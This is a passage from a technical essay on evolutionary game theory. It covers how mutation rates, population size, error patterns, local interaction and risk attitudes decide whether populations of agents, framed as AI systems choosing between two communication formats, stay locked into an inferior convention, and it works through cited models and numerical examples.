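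Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, found almost the same dividing line for ordinary two-by-two games with equal mutation rates. When payoffs have no influence, the most common states in a population of N players are the two uniform ones if the mutation rate is below 1/(N + 2), and an even split if it is above. They then simulated a prisoner's dilemma at two population sizes, with the same payoffs and a mutation rate of 0.01. With 50 players, the most common state was universal defection, with a smaller peak at universal cooperation. With 10,000 players, there was a single peak at about 14 percent cooperators, which matches the deterministic equation.

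Above the dividing line, drift still moves the peaks towards 0 and 100 percent A-agents. They lie at the resting points of the replicator-mutator equation with both mutation rates reduced by 1/N. With u = v = 0.002, a very large population has 7.0 percent A-agents in the B state and 87.5 percent in the A state. With 1,000 agents, the peaks are at 3.4 and 94.5 percent. When the two mutation rates are equal, the A state of a very large population disappears at a rate of about 0.0028, but the corresponding peak at N = 1,000 remains until about 0.0038.

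A peak is a share at which the population spends more time than at neighbouring shares, but the population can still spend very little of its total time there. In the last example, with both rates at 0.002, the population spends only about 2 percent of its time above the tipping share.

### Simulations, and what they owe to nonlinear payoffs

Arnoldt and colleagues checked their formula against simulations with 1,000 individuals. Their first example uses the payoffs that rise and then fall as a behaviour spreads, with u = v = 0.0005. A earns more than B when its share of the population is below about 20 percent, less from there to about 70 percent, and more again above that. The population switched at random between three metastable states. Drift holds it at universal B, selection at the 20 percent mixture, and both at universal A.

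This result requires nonlinear payoffs, at least when deviating alone from either universal A or universal B gives a lower payoff. In an ordinary two-by-two game with two conventions, payoffs are linear and the distribution has at most two peaks. (If each behaviour instead has a higher payoff when it is rare, three peaks are possible, because drift can add one at each end to the peak at the mixture that selection favours.) With payoffs of arbitrary shape, the number of peaks in a very large population has no limit. Arnoldt and colleagues showed this with payoffs that oscillate as the shares change, though they did not consider such payoffs realistic.

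In their second example, B earns more than A whatever share of the population uses each. With both mutation rates at 0.001, the density is highest at universal B and lowest at universal A. They then lowered u to 0.0005 and raised v to 0.0015. A new peak appeared at universal A, and the old one moved from universal B to a mixture. The payoffs were nonlinear here too, but the change can be explained without that. Nu fell from 1 to 0.5, which made the density rise toward universal A, and Nv rose from 1 to 1.5, which made it fall to zero at universal B.

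Arnoldt and colleagues conclude that a behaviour with a payoff disadvantage can have its own metastable state if it mutates less often. That is correct, but a population may hardly ever be in that state. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the running example, a B-agent earns 5 from a partner that uses A. The same two mutation rates would still put a peak at universal A, but the selection factor there is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million, compared with 1 at universal B.

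In a third example, selection favoured an even split, but asymmetric mutation could remove that state. The average mutation rate was 0.005 throughout. With equal rates, the density peaked at 50 percent A. With u = 0.0075 and v = 0.0025, the peak moved to about 33 percent. With u = 0.0095 and v = 0.0005, this peak disappeared, and the density was highest at universal B. The payoffs contain squared terms, but these cancel in the difference between A and B, which is 0.015(1 − 2x), so an ordinary two-by-two game could produce the same result.

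The formula becomes less accurate as selection gets stronger. In the game just described, Arnoldt and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by a factor and compared the formula with the exact distribution. The two agreed well up to a factor of about 1, where the largest difference in fitness is 0.015. At a factor of 50, the formula still gave the overall trend but not the exact values. In the running example, the largest difference in fitness is 0.03, equivalent to a factor of 2, so the error should be small.

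### Rare mutation and the chance of taking over

If mutation is rare enough, a mutant's descendants either die out or take over before the next mutant appears. The population then nearly always consists entirely of A-agents or entirely of B-agents. A mutant's fixation probability is the probability that its behaviour spreads from it alone to the whole population.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that under these conditions one can ignore all the mixed states. The time spent at each convention follows from a small table of transition rates between each pair of conventions, and these rates depend only on how often a mutant arises and how likely it is to take over. Veller and Hayward (2018), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, explain that this works because the wait for a mutant is much longer than the time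 it then takes to spread or die out.

According to *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012), mutation is rare enough if its rate is below 1/(N ln N), which is about one in 7,000 for 1,000 agents, unless each behaviour does best against the other. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, make the stricter assumption that the rate is far below 1/N², which is one in a million for 1,000 agents.

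For a single A-agent among B-agents, Fudenberg and colleagues give the fixation probability as

ρ_A = 1 / [1 + Σ_i Π_j f_B(j)/f_A(j)],

where the sum runs over i from 1 to N − 1 and each product over j from 1 to i, and f_A(j) and f_B(j) are the fitnesses when j agents use A. Each product measures how strongly selection opposes the mutant's descendants on their way from one agent to i + 1. The sum is therefore dominated by the region around the tipping share, where the accumulated opposition is greatest.

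In the running example, a lone A-agent among B-agents takes over about once in 2.48 million attempts, and a lone B-agent among A-agents about once in 17,400. Without selection, either would succeed once in 1,000. Under the formula that Veller and Hayward quote for a constant difference in fitness, a mutant with a 1 percent disadvantage would succeed about once in 2.3 million attempts. A's advantage once more than 60 percent of agents use it therefore helps its first user very little.

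The ratio of the time spent at the two conventions follows from a simple balance. A population at universal B produces A-mutants at rate Nv, and a fraction ρ_A of them take over. A population at universal A produces B-mutants at rate Nu, and a fraction ρ_B take over. In the long run there must be as many moves in one direction as in the other, so

(time at A)/(time at B) = (v/u) · (ρ_A/ρ_B) = (v/u) · Π f_A(j)/f_B(j),

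with j now running over all shares from 1 to N − 1. When s is small, the logarithm of each ratio is close to s(5x − 3). The average of 5x − 3 over all shares is −0.5, and so

(time at A)/(time at B) ≈ (v/u) · exp(−0.5Ns).

For 1,000 agents, the exponential is e^(−5), or about 1/148. If u and v are equal, the population spends less than 1 percent of its time at the better convention. For it to spend equal time at both conventions, v must be about 148 times u (143 using the exact product). For 10,000 agents, the exponential is e^(−50), which no plausible bias in rare errors could offset.

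The stationary distribution gives the same ratio. When both rates are very low, almost all its mass lies near the ends, in amounts proportional to 1/(Nv) at universal B and e^(−0.5Ns)/(Nu) at universal A. Arnoldt and colleagues remark that differences between the mutation rates have only weak effects when mutation is rare. This is true of the distribution's shape between the ends, but the division of time between them depends on v/u however low both rates are.

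The influence of v/u depends on the model. Fudenberg and Imhof contrast their result with earlier models in which agents nearly always choose the best reply. In those models, a lone mutant cannot start a takeover, so several mistakes have to coincide, and v/u makes no difference in the limit of rare mutation as long as it stays within fixed bounds.

### Bias against population size

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, derived a similar condition for a version of the Moran process in which fitness is an exponential function of payoff. Some ratio of mutation rates can always reverse a payoff disadvantage, as long as selection strength is finite. But the condition depends only on the logarithm of that ratio, whereas population size and selection strength enter directly. In the running example, the population spends equal time in each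 convention when N = (2/s) ln(v/u).

| Ratio of v to u | Population in which A and B get equal time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 139 |
| 10 | 461 |
| 100 | 921 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,763 |

A given bias in rare errors therefore has a large effect in a small population and almost none in a large one. Population size N is again the number of agents that choose independently, so for ten sets of identical copies N is 10 and the exponential is about 0.95. The population then divides its time almost exactly in the ratio of v to u, and the payoffs have almost no effect on which format prevails.

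Frequent mutation is another matter. When Nu and Nv are well above 1, the "−1" in each exponent hardly matters, and the stationary distribution is close to

exp{N[v ln x + u ln(1 − x) + s(2.5x² − 3x)]}.

Here N multiplies the mutation terms as well as the selection term, so a larger population amplifies any advantage one state has, and that advantage can come from mutation bias. If v is ten times u, a very large population spends nearly all its time in the A state once v exceeds about 0.0015. This is only a third of the value of v at which the B state disappears from the deterministic equation.

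In a population of 10,000, changing how often mutations occur can reverse which state the population spends more time in, even if the mutation bias stays the same. With v = 0.002 and u = 0.0002, the population spends over 100,000 times as long in the A state as in the B state. With v at one in a million and u at one in ten million, the bias is still tenfold, but the population spends about 5 × 10²⁰ times as long in B as in A. An operator can therefore use biased errors to keep a large population off an inferior convention only if the errors are frequent enough to compete with selection.

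### Small populations

In a small population, it matters that an agent doesn't meet itself. Suppose that half of the agents use each convention. An A-agent then has N/2 − 1 possible partners that use A and N/2 that use B, and for a B-agent these numbers are reversed. Write a, b, c and d for the payoffs of A against A, A against B, B against A and B against B. A earns more at the even split if

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

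Antal and colleagues proved that, with equal mutation rates, A is the more common behaviour on average if and only if this condition holds. In a large population, the condition reduces to risk dominance. With two agents, it becomes b > c, because two agents that use different conventions never meet a partner that uses the same one.

The proof uses symmetry. If the two sides are equal, then for every j, A's advantage when j agents use A equals B's advantage when j agents use B. The stationary distribution is therefore symmetric, and both behaviours are equally common on average. Raising a or b shifts the distribution towards A, and raising c or d shifts it towards B. The result holds for any mutation rate and any strength of selection, provided that payoffs are linear in the shares and agents respond only to payoff differences. The Moran process with fitness equal to 1 plus s times payoff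 meets the second condition only when selection is weak.

In the running example, the condition would require N to be less than −2, so with equal mutation rates B is more common at every population size. For 1,000 agents, the correction changes the exponent only from −5 to −5.01. The correction matters when neither convention is strongly risk-dominant. If a B-agent earned 0.9 instead of 2 from a mismatch, A would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but it would be more common only in populations of more than 20.

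Antal and colleagues also showed that the correction disappears if individuals can interact with themselves. This may be the more realistic assumption for identical copies of one system, since a copy can easily interact with another copy.

### Strong selection

When selection is strong, risk dominance no longer determines which convention prevails. In the Moran process, a convention's chance of spreading depends on the ratio of the fitnesses, which is approximately a function of their difference only when both are near 1. Fudenberg and colleagues used payoffs as fitnesses and assumed that mutation is rare. In a large population with two conventions, the one with the higher average logarithm of payoff then prevails, where the average is taken over all possible shares of the population using a given convention, from 0 to 1. Because very low payoffs reduce this average sharply, a convention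 that does very badly when the population is mixed is at a disadvantage.

In their example with three languages, everyone earns 10 if all speak the first, 9 if all speak the second and 8 if all speak the third, while speakers who are mismatched earn 1. A large population then speaks the first language nearly all the time. If speakers of the third language earn 2.5 from a mismatch instead, the third language prevails, although everyone would earn more if all spoke the first. The first language is still risk-dominant over the third, since 10 + 1 is more than 2.5 + 8. But a lone speaker of the first language among speakers of the third earns an eighth of what they earn, whereas a lone speaker of the third among speakers of the first earns a quarter. As in the running example, the higher payoff from a mismatch protects the inferior convention.

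Fudenberg and Imhof give another example with three conventions, which have payoffs of 1, 2.5 and 4 when everyone follows them. An agent that follows the second or third gets only 0.1 when its partner follows the first. With equal mutation rates, a population of 10 agents spends 72 percent of its time at the first convention, the worst of the three, while a population of 50 spends 92 percent at the third, the best. A larger population thus spends more time at the better convention here, but more at the worse one in the running example.

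Fudenberg and Imhof then made users of the second convention a hundred times less likely to make mistakes. With this change, the population of 10 spent 87 percent of its time at that convention, up from 6 percent. The population of 50 spent 0.4 percent of its time there, up from almost nothing, and still spent 91 percent at the third convention.

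## How long a population stays in the inferior convention

The stationary distribution gives only the proportion of time a population spends at each convention, so the length of each stay needs a separate calculation. A population that spends 99 percent of its time at B might switch to A and back every week or once in a million years.

### Escape as a climb against selection

Suppose that all 1,000 agents use B and one switches to A by mistake. Selection works against A until 600 agents use it, so A usually disappears within a few generations. (A generation is the time in which an average agent copies about once.) To reach the tipping share, A has to gain agents by chance, over many steps, more often than its payoff warrants.

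The payoff disadvantages along the way add up to a barrier. At share x, A's disadvantage is 3 − 5x, and its sum over all shares from 0 to 0.6 is 0.9. On the way from universal A down to the tipping share, B's disadvantage adds up to 0.4. Multiplied by Ns, these sums give the barriers when mutation is rare, which are 0.9Ns out of B and 0.4Ns out of A. For any payoffs a, b, c and d, in the order A-A, A-B, B-A and B-B, the barrier out of B is

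Ns(d − b)² / [2(a − b − c + d)],

and the barrier out of A has (a − c)² in place of (d − b)². The wait grows roughly as e raised to the height of the barrier.

For nearly all of this wait, the population has few or no A-agents. In the running example, the successful climb takes only a few hundred generations, about as long as a slide back from the tipping share, so watching for a gradual build-up of A would give little warning. Failed climbs have no lasting effect, so a population that has used B for a million generations is no closer to leaving it than one that has just arrived.

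### The switching-time formula

DeVille and Galiardi derived the expected wait for a Moran process with two conventions. Let x_B be the share of A in the B state and x_T the share at the unstable point. Let Ω₊ and Ω₋ be the rates at which the number of A-agents steps up and down, divided by N. The expected time to pass from the B state to the A state is then

τ = 2π / {Ω₊(x_B) √[Φ''(x_B) · |Φ''(x_T)|]} · exp{N[Φ(x_T) − Φ(x_B)]}.

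The function Φ has a valley at each stable state and a hilltop at the unstable point. The exponent contains the height of the hilltop above the valley, multiplied by N. The prefactor, which multiplies the exponential, depends on how sharply the valley and the hilltop curve, and flatter ones make the wait longer. The prefactor does not depend on N, so population size affects the wait almost entirely through the exponential.

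There are two ways to calculate the landscape. The diffusion approximation replaces the individual steps with continuous random motion that has the same average and variance, which gives

Φ(x) = −2 ∫ (Ω₊ − Ω₋)/(Ω₊ + Ω₋) dx.

The WKB approximation, a method that physicists developed for quantum mechanics, keeps the individual steps. It assumes that the population first settles into a characteristic spread of shares around the B state, and that this spread then leaks away slowly over the hilltop. The formula for τ keeps its form, but Φ gives way to

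Ψ(x) = ∫ ln(Ω₋/Ω₊) dx.

Only the WKB version has the right exponent as N grows without limit. The two versions nearly agree when upward and downward steps are almost equally frequent, because they differ only at third order and above in the imbalance. In the running example without mutation, both give a barrier of 8.84, slightly below the weak-selection formula's 9, and they differ by about 0.0003. Even with a million agents, the difference would be only about 0.3 in an exponent of more than 8,800.

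DeVille and Galiardi compared both versions with simulations of 1,000 individuals, averaging 1,000 runs. In their first game, they simulated only mutation rates of 0.06 and above, because the switch took too long at lower rates. At the lower end of this range, both predictions fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the simulated times. Closer to the rate at which the two stable states disappear, both fell outside the interval but still agreed with each other, so agreement between the two approximations doesn't guarantee that either is accurate, particularly where the barrier is low.

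### The running example

Let u = v = 0.0001, so that one in 10,000 copies of either convention mutates into the other. A population of 1,000 B-agents then produces an A-mutant about once in ten generations. One A-mutant in 2.48 million takes over, so a first estimate of the time until the population switches to A is about 25 million generations. One B-mutant in 17,400 takes over a population of A-agents, so the switch back to B takes about 174,000 generations.

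Both estimates are somewhat too long because they assume that each mutant's descendants succeed or fail alone, but at this mutation rate new mutants sometimes join the descendants of an earlier one. The exact step rates of the Moran process give about 19 million generations for leaving B and 140,000 for leaving A. The formula for τ would underestimate the wait at B by about 40 percent because it assumes a bell-shaped spread around the B state, but with Nv at only 0.1 the population usually contains no A-agents.

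The same mutation rates give very different waits at other population sizes.

| Agents that choose independently | Generations before leaving B | Generations before leaving A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 100 | about 20,000 | about 12,000 |
| 1,000 | about 19 million | about 140,000 |
| 10,000 | about 3 × 10³⁹ | about 2 × 10¹⁸ |

With 10 or 100 agents, the barrier hardly matters, and the population mainly has to wait for mutants. Ten agents produce one mutant every 1,000 generations, and about one mutant in ten takes over. With 10,000 agents, both conventions are permanent for practical purposes. Over the very long run, the population would still spend far more time at B than at A, but if it starts at A, it will not leave by chance within any observable time.

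More frequent mutation towards A lowers the barrier out of B. With u = 0, the barrier falls to zero as v approaches 0.0045, the value at which the B state disappears from the deterministic equation.

| v | Barrier out of B, as a multiple of Ns | Exponential factor for 1,000 agents | Exponential factor for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.90 | 8,100 | 10³⁹ |
| 0.001 | 0.52 | 180 | 3 × 10²² |
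| 0.002 | 0.29 | 17 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 0.003 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 260,000 |
| 0.004 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 10 |

Near the threshold, the barrier falls as the 3/2 power of the distance between v and the threshold, so it is already very low some way before the B state disappears. With 1,000 agents, a v of 0.002 reduces the wait to about 10,000 generations, although the B state is still stable in the deterministic equation. With 10,000 agents, v has to be much closer to the threshold for the wait to be that short.

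### "Locked in" is a claim about time

How long these stays last in years depends on what counts as a generation. If agents reconsider their format after every conversation and have one conversation a minute, the 19 million generations at B last about 36 years and the 140,000 at A about three months. If they reconsider only at a weekly software update, the stay at B lasts about 365,000 years and the stay at A about 2,700. If they change only when a developer releases a new model, hardly any population will leave either convention by chance. However, the mutation rates must be measured over the same unit, and a new release may well change far more than one agent in 10,000.

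On such timescales, payoffs will probably change before luck moves the population. The expected wait grows exponentially with the barrier, so a moderate change in payoff can have a very large effect on it. Suppose a converter lets an A-agent earn 2 instead of 0 from a partner that uses B. The tipping share falls from 60 to 33 percent, and the barrier out of B falls from 0.9Ns to 0.17Ns. With 1,000 agents and the same mutation rates, the expected stay at B drops from 19 million generations to about 20,000. The converter doesn't change the gain from having everyone at A. Anyone who claims that agents are locked in should therefore state a period and explain why the payoffs and the number of independent choosers will stay roughly constant during it.

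### Local interaction

All these waiting times assume that any agent may meet any other. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that who meets whom can greatly change how quickly a population reaches the convention predicted for the long run. He found that in large populations where everyone meets everyone, history largely determines which convention agents follow, but when agents meet only a few neighbours, the population can reach the predicted convention soon enough for the prediction to matter.

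Agents in this model occasionally switch to the best reply to what their partners currently do, rather than copying according to payoff, and with a small probability ε they make a mistake. The difficulty of leaving a convention therefore depends on how many mistakes must coincide. If all 1,000 agents in the running example meet one another, about 400 must switch to B by mistake before the rest follow them from A to B, and about 600 must switch to A by mistake for the opposite move. In practice, a population of this size will never move from A to B. The wait for that move grows as ε^(−400) when mistakes become rare, according to Weidenholzer's 2010 survey, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*.

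Suppose instead that the agents are arranged in a circle and each deals only with its two neighbours. Everyone uses A until one agent switches to B by mistake. Each of its neighbours now has one partner using B and one using A. Since B is risk-dominant, a neighbour that reconsiders will switch to B. If it does so before the first agent corrects its mistake, the two adjacent B-agents each have a partner using B, so neither switches back. B then spreads round the circle one neighbour at a time. Because a single mistake can start this spread, the wait grows only as 1/ε.

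If each agent deals with k neighbours on either side, k adjacent mistakes can start the spread of B, whatever the size of the population. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, a small block of B does not spread unaided, but further single mistakes at its edges enlarge it. Weidenholzer gives a wait of the order of ε^(−2) for this case, and this exponent does not depend on N either.

This contagion works only for a risk-dominant convention, because a behaviour must be the best reply when half of an agent's neighbours use it. In the running example, local interaction therefore moves the population quickly from the better convention to the inferior one but does very little to move it back. An A-agent at the edge of an A cluster has one neighbour of each kind, so it does better by switching to B, and the cluster shrinks. For the population to leave universal B on the circle, at least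 500 agents must make mistakes at the same time. If a B-agent earned nothing from a mismatch, A would be risk-dominant, and a single well-placed mistake would be enough for agents on the same circle to switch from B to A.

Letting agents choose where they interact can help the better convention even when it is not risk-dominant. Weidenholzer describes a model by Ely with two locations, where agents meet only others at their own location. One agent that moves to the empty location and uses the better convention there can attract everyone else, because they earn more by joining it than by staying. Its former neighbours suffer no mismatches in the meantime. Anwar added limits on movement. With the running example's payoffs, his condition implies that B prevails at both locations if neither can hold more than 60 percent of all agents. If they can hold more, A prevails at one location and B at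 the other in the long run.

### Noisy choice

Frequent mistakes can also make the wait short when everyone meets everyone. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, studied agents that usually choose the best reply but err more often when the error costs less. If a share x of the population uses the risk-dominant convention, an agent that reconsiders chooses it with probability

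1 / (1 + exp{β[1 − (2 + α)x]}).

A larger β means less noise. When nobody yet uses the risk-dominant convention, an agent picks it by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^β), the initial error rate. The gain α compares what a lone deviator loses at each convention. In the running example these losses are 3 at B and 2 at A, so the gain from moving from A to B is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5.

Kreindler and Young proved that there is a critical noise level for each gain. Below it, the wait for a majority to adopt the risk-dominant convention grows exponentially with N. Above it, the wait stays below a fixed limit however large the population is, because the noise removes the other convention's stable state, as frequent mutation does. If the initial error rate is above about 12 percent, any positive gain is enough. At lower error rates (β above 2), a sufficient condition is

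α > (e^(β − 1) + 4 − e)/β − 2.

The gain must exceed about 0.8 at an error rate of 5 percent, and about 6 at 1 percent. When the gain is well above the threshold, the waits are very short, roughly 20 to 50 revisions per agent at an error rate of about 5 percent.

Agents that judge by a small sample need even less noise. If an agent in the running example looks only at its last two partners, one B-user among them makes B the better reply. When a share y of the population uses B, the chance that at least one of the two is a B-user is 2y − y², which is more than y as long as both conventions are present. B therefore spreads from any positive share. For samples of d agents, Kreindler and Young showed that the wait stays bounded at every noise level if α exceeds d − 2.

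*Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, a second paper by Kreindler and Young (2012), extends the result to agents that respond only to fixed neighbours. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, the wait is bounded for any network whenever the gain exceeds 0.83 and the error rate is at least 5 percent. With a gain of at least 1.5 and the same error rate, a majority adopts the better convention within 80 revision periods on average in any finite network without isolated agents. These conditions matter because, on a random network with little overlap between neighbourhoods, the wait still grows exponentially with the network's size unless the gain is very large.

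Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, found a bound that holds for any network, including one whose links keep changing. They draw a straight line that stays below the curve of adoption probabilities and meets it where all neighbours have adopted. If this line starts at a height L above zero and crosses the diagonal at share p, the expected wait for a share q below p is at most

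(7.2/L) · {1 + ln[p/(p − q)]}.

With L at 0.05, a population reaches half of p within about 240 revisions per agent. This bound holds only if L is positive. L can be zero or negative when the new practice is only slightly better, when matching neighbours matters a great deal, or when agents rarely err. In that case, for some kinds of network, the wait grows without limit as the network gets larger.

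These results concern moves to the risk-dominant convention, which can be the inferior one, although words such as "innovation" and "status quo" can make them look like a general cure for inferior conventions. Kreindler and Young define the innovation as the risk-dominant convention and note that it need not pay more when everyone uses it. In the running example, their "innovation" is B, and their condition implies that an error rate of about 6 percent among A-agents is enough to carry a population of any size from A to B within a limited time. Arieli and colleagues assume that the new practice keeps its own advantage even when partners do not use it. An agent that adopts it alone still loses the benefit of matching, but the better practice always earns more when partners are evenly split, so it is risk-dominant by assumption. That assumption does not hold for A in the running example, because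 a lone A-agent gets nothing from its better format.

All these results describe a faster move towards the risk-dominant convention. This helps a population leave an inferior convention only if the better one is also risk-dominant, as A would be if a B-agent earned nothing from a mismatch. The gain would then be one third, and an error rate of about 7 percent would be enough to end the inferior convention quickly.

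### Inefficient languages without a barrier

Some poor outcomes persist in an infinite population even though no barrier protects them, but a finite population can leave them after a single mutation. Fox and Shamma's *Language Evolution in Finite Populations* gives an example from a simple model of language. Each agent has one table that assigns a symbol to every object and another that assigns an object to every symbol. Agents score higher when they communicate more objects correctly, both as speakers and as hearers. Under the replicator equation, a substantial range of starting mixtures leads an infinite population to settle on a language that confuses some objects.

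In Fox and Shamma's finite model, an agent picked at random adopts the language of one of the agents with the highest payoff or, with a small probability ε, takes a random language. They proved that, as ε goes to zero, a population of at least three agents spends almost all its time using languages that communicate as many objects as possible. When everyone shares any worse language, one suitable mutant is enough to start the move to one of these languages. If there are as many symbols as objects, moving back requires at least half the population to mutate.

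One of their examples shows why the first step does not lower an agent's payoff. The speakers of a poor language for three objects use the same symbol for the first two, and hearers misread the symbol for the third, so only one object in three is communicated correctly. The mutant has a separate symbol for each object and understands the residents' symbol for the third. As a speaker it does no worse than the residents, and as a hearer it gets two objects right instead of one. It therefore has a higher payoff from the start, unlike a lone A-agent in the running example.

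In other cases the suitable mutant does only as well as the residents. The poor languages are not inferior conventions in the strict sense, because a single agent can abandon them without losing anything. They persist in the infinite model only because it has no mutation.

Even without a barrier, the wait can be long if suitable mutants are rare. The proof concerns the limit of very small ε and doesn't put an upper bound on the waiting time. With three objects and three symbols there are 729 possible languages, and with five of each nearly 10 million, so a mutation that picks one at random will rarely produce a language that repairs the fault.

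## How the pattern of errors decides which convention wins in the long run

Most of the waiting times above came from models in which agents copy one another. Economists have more often studied agents that choose the best reply to the current population but occasionally err. Under this rule, a population leaves a convention only when many agents err at about the same time, and the prediction of which convention wins in the long run can reverse if agents err more often at one convention than at the other.

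### Counting errors

The basic result comes from *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993). In a simple version of these models, every agent chooses the best reply to the previous period's shares of A and B, but with a small probability ε does the opposite. Without errors, the 1,000 agents in the running example all adopt B in one step if they start below 60 percent A, and all adopt A if they start above it. Whichever convention they adopt is then permanent. With errors, the population can move from any state to any other in one step, so there is only one stationary distribution.

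Mailath and colleagues looked at what happens to this distribution as ε approaches zero. A convention is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive fraction of its time there in the limit. In the running example, leaving universal B takes about 600 simultaneous errors and leaving universal A about 400. Moves in the two directions must balance in the long run, so

(time at A)/(time at B) ≈ ε^600/ε^400 = ε^200.

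There are as many ways to pick 600 agents out of 1,000 as to pick 400, so the number of combinations cancels out of the ratio. With ε at 0.01, the ratio is about 10^(−400), and it approaches zero as ε does. The inferior convention B is therefore the only stochastically stable one.

The same reasoning favours the risk-dominant convention in any two-by-two coordination game, because its basin of attraction covers more than half of the possible shares. The payoff when everyone uses A matters only because it affects the tipping share. That payoff would have to rise from 4 to more than 5 before universal A became stochastically stable.

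With ε at 0.01, even the easier of the two moves takes about 10^512 periods, so "long run" understates the time involved. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) prefer "ultralong run" and keep "long run" for the time a population takes to settle at the equilibrium its starting point leads to.

### Error rates that differ between conventions

The calculation assumes that agents err equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that this fits badly with the usual interpretation of errors as experiments. The payoffs in their example, 8, 0, 4 and 6, are double those in the running example, so the best replies are the same. When everyone plays A, agents already earn the highest payoff in the game and have little reason to try anything else, but they might well experiment when everyone plays B, in the hope of reaching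 A.

Let u be the error rate when A is the best reply and v the error rate when B is. The ratio of time spent at A to time spent at B is then about v^600/u^400, so A prevails if v is greater than u^(2/3). If u is 0.01, agents at B must err at a rate above about 0.046, or roughly once in 21 choices. Above that rate, a large population spends nearly all its time at A, the better convention.

As errors vanish, a difference in error rates can still affect which convention wins only if the rates are different powers of a common rate. Suppose agents at B always err five times as often as agents at A. If the rates are 5 and 1 percent, the population spends more than a billion times as long at A as at B, but at 0.5 and 0.1 percent, B is favored just as strongly. A fivefold difference stops being enough to favor A when the error rate at A falls slightly below 1 percent. Bergin and Lipman note that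 fixed multiples of one common rate leave the stochastically stable conventions unchanged. But actual agents' error rates don't vanish, so a fixed multiple may still determine which convention prevails.

Bergin and Lipman's theorem is much more general than this example. For any division of time between the conventions that is consistent with the process without errors, some set of arbitrarily small error rates produces a long-run division as close to it as one likes. In the running example every division qualifies, since both conventions are permanent without errors. They assume that errors make every state reachable, that the chance of each move varies continuously with the error rates, and that moves out of a state depend only on the error rate in that state.

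For two conventions, the proof keeps the sum of the two error rates fixed at a small value and varies how it is split between A and B. If A's share is zero, a population that reaches A never leaves, so in the long run it spends all its time there, and the same holds for B if B's share is zero. Gradually shifting the split from one extreme to the other changes the division of time continuously, so every intermediate division of time occurs at some split. For more than two conventions, the proof needs a fixed-point argument.

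Bergin and Lipman argued that rare errors yield a definite prediction only when combined with an account of why agents make them. They mention several possible accounts without claiming that any particular pattern of errors is the right one. In one account, by Lawrence Blume, agents experiment less in a state the more often the population has been there. The conventions that a population visits early then become harder to leave, and several long-run outcomes are again possible.

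### Do agents err less where errors cost more?

van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, answered with a theory of mistakes. An agent can lower its error probability ε by taking care, but care costs δc(ε), and this cost rises without limit as ε approaches zero. The agent takes more care until a further reduction in ε would cost as much as it saves:

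−δc′(ε) = l,

where l is the average payoff that the agent loses when it errs.

In the running example, an agent that errs alone loses 3 at B and 2 at A, so agents take more care at B. One of van Damme and Weibull's cost functions, c(ε) = ε − ln ε, gives an error probability of ε = δ/(δ + l), where l is the average loss from an error. If an agent that errs picks its format by tossing a coin, l is 1.5 at B and 1 at A. With δ at 0.01, agents err with probability 0.0066 at B and 0.0099 at A. As care takes less effort and δ shrinks, both probabilities fall to zero and their ratio approaches 1.5. Because the ratio approaches a fixed number, the original prediction stands. At any positive error rate, the difference makes B harder to leave, and B already has the larger basin of attraction.

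For more general games, van Damme and Weibull need regularity conditions on the cost function to ensure that all error probabilities fall at the same rate. They also give an example that violates these conditions. More than one equilibrium may be stochastically stable in that example, but the risk-dominant one is still among them.

The economist Ivar Kolstad argues that the result holds because van Damme and Weibull's players consider payoff losses when they choose how often to err, not because of control costs. If errors are mistakes, their rate depends on what agents would lose by deviating. Agents would lose more at B, the inferior convention, so they should err less often there. If errors are experiments, the rate depends on what agents currently earn, which is less at B, so errors should be more frequent there.

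Both kinds of error probably occur among AI agents. A malformed message is a mistake, and a developer's trial of another format is an experiment. If the mistake rate is about 1 percent under either convention, experiments would have to raise the error rate at B by nearly 4 percentage points before A prevailed under best reply. An operator who is content with universal B because every job gets done may never run that many experiments.

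Even a large difference in error rates may not change which convention wins in the long run when agents deal only with their neighbours. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi proved in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that, in games with local interaction and for any given pattern of error rates, only the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable once the population is large enough. This does not contradict Bergin and Lipman, who fix the population size before choosing the error rates.

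The circle of 1,000 agents described earlier shows why. One error can start B spreading from neighbour to neighbour, while leaving universal B takes at least 500 errors at once. With error rates of e at A and e^k at B, A prevails only if 500k is less than 1, so k must be below 0.002. If e is 0.01, agents at B would have to act against their best reply more than 99 percent of the time. On a larger circle, k would have to be even smaller.

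### Agents that seek or avoid risk

An agent's attitude to risk can change the outcome without any difference in error rates. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replaced the average payoff in the best-reply calculation with

(1/β) ln E[exp(βX)],

where X is the uncertain payoff from meeting a random partner and E denotes the average. If β is positive, good outcomes count for more and the agent is risk-seeking. If β is negative, bad outcomes count for more and it is risk-averse. As β approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average.

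One of their examples has exactly the payoffs of the running example. When half the population uses each format, A yields 4 or 0 and B yields 2 or 3. A risk-neutral agent values these prospects at 2 and 2.5. With β = 1 the values are 3.3 and 2.6, so the agent picks A, and with β = −1 they are 0.7 and 2.4. The tipping share at which agents switch to A is

(e^(3β) − 1)/(e^(4β) − e^(2β) + e^(3β) − 1).

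It is 89 percent for β = −1, 60 percent for risk-neutral agents and 29 percent for β = 1. It falls below one half when β exceeds about 0.28. Reaching A then takes fewer errors than leaving it, so A, the better convention, becomes stochastically stable.

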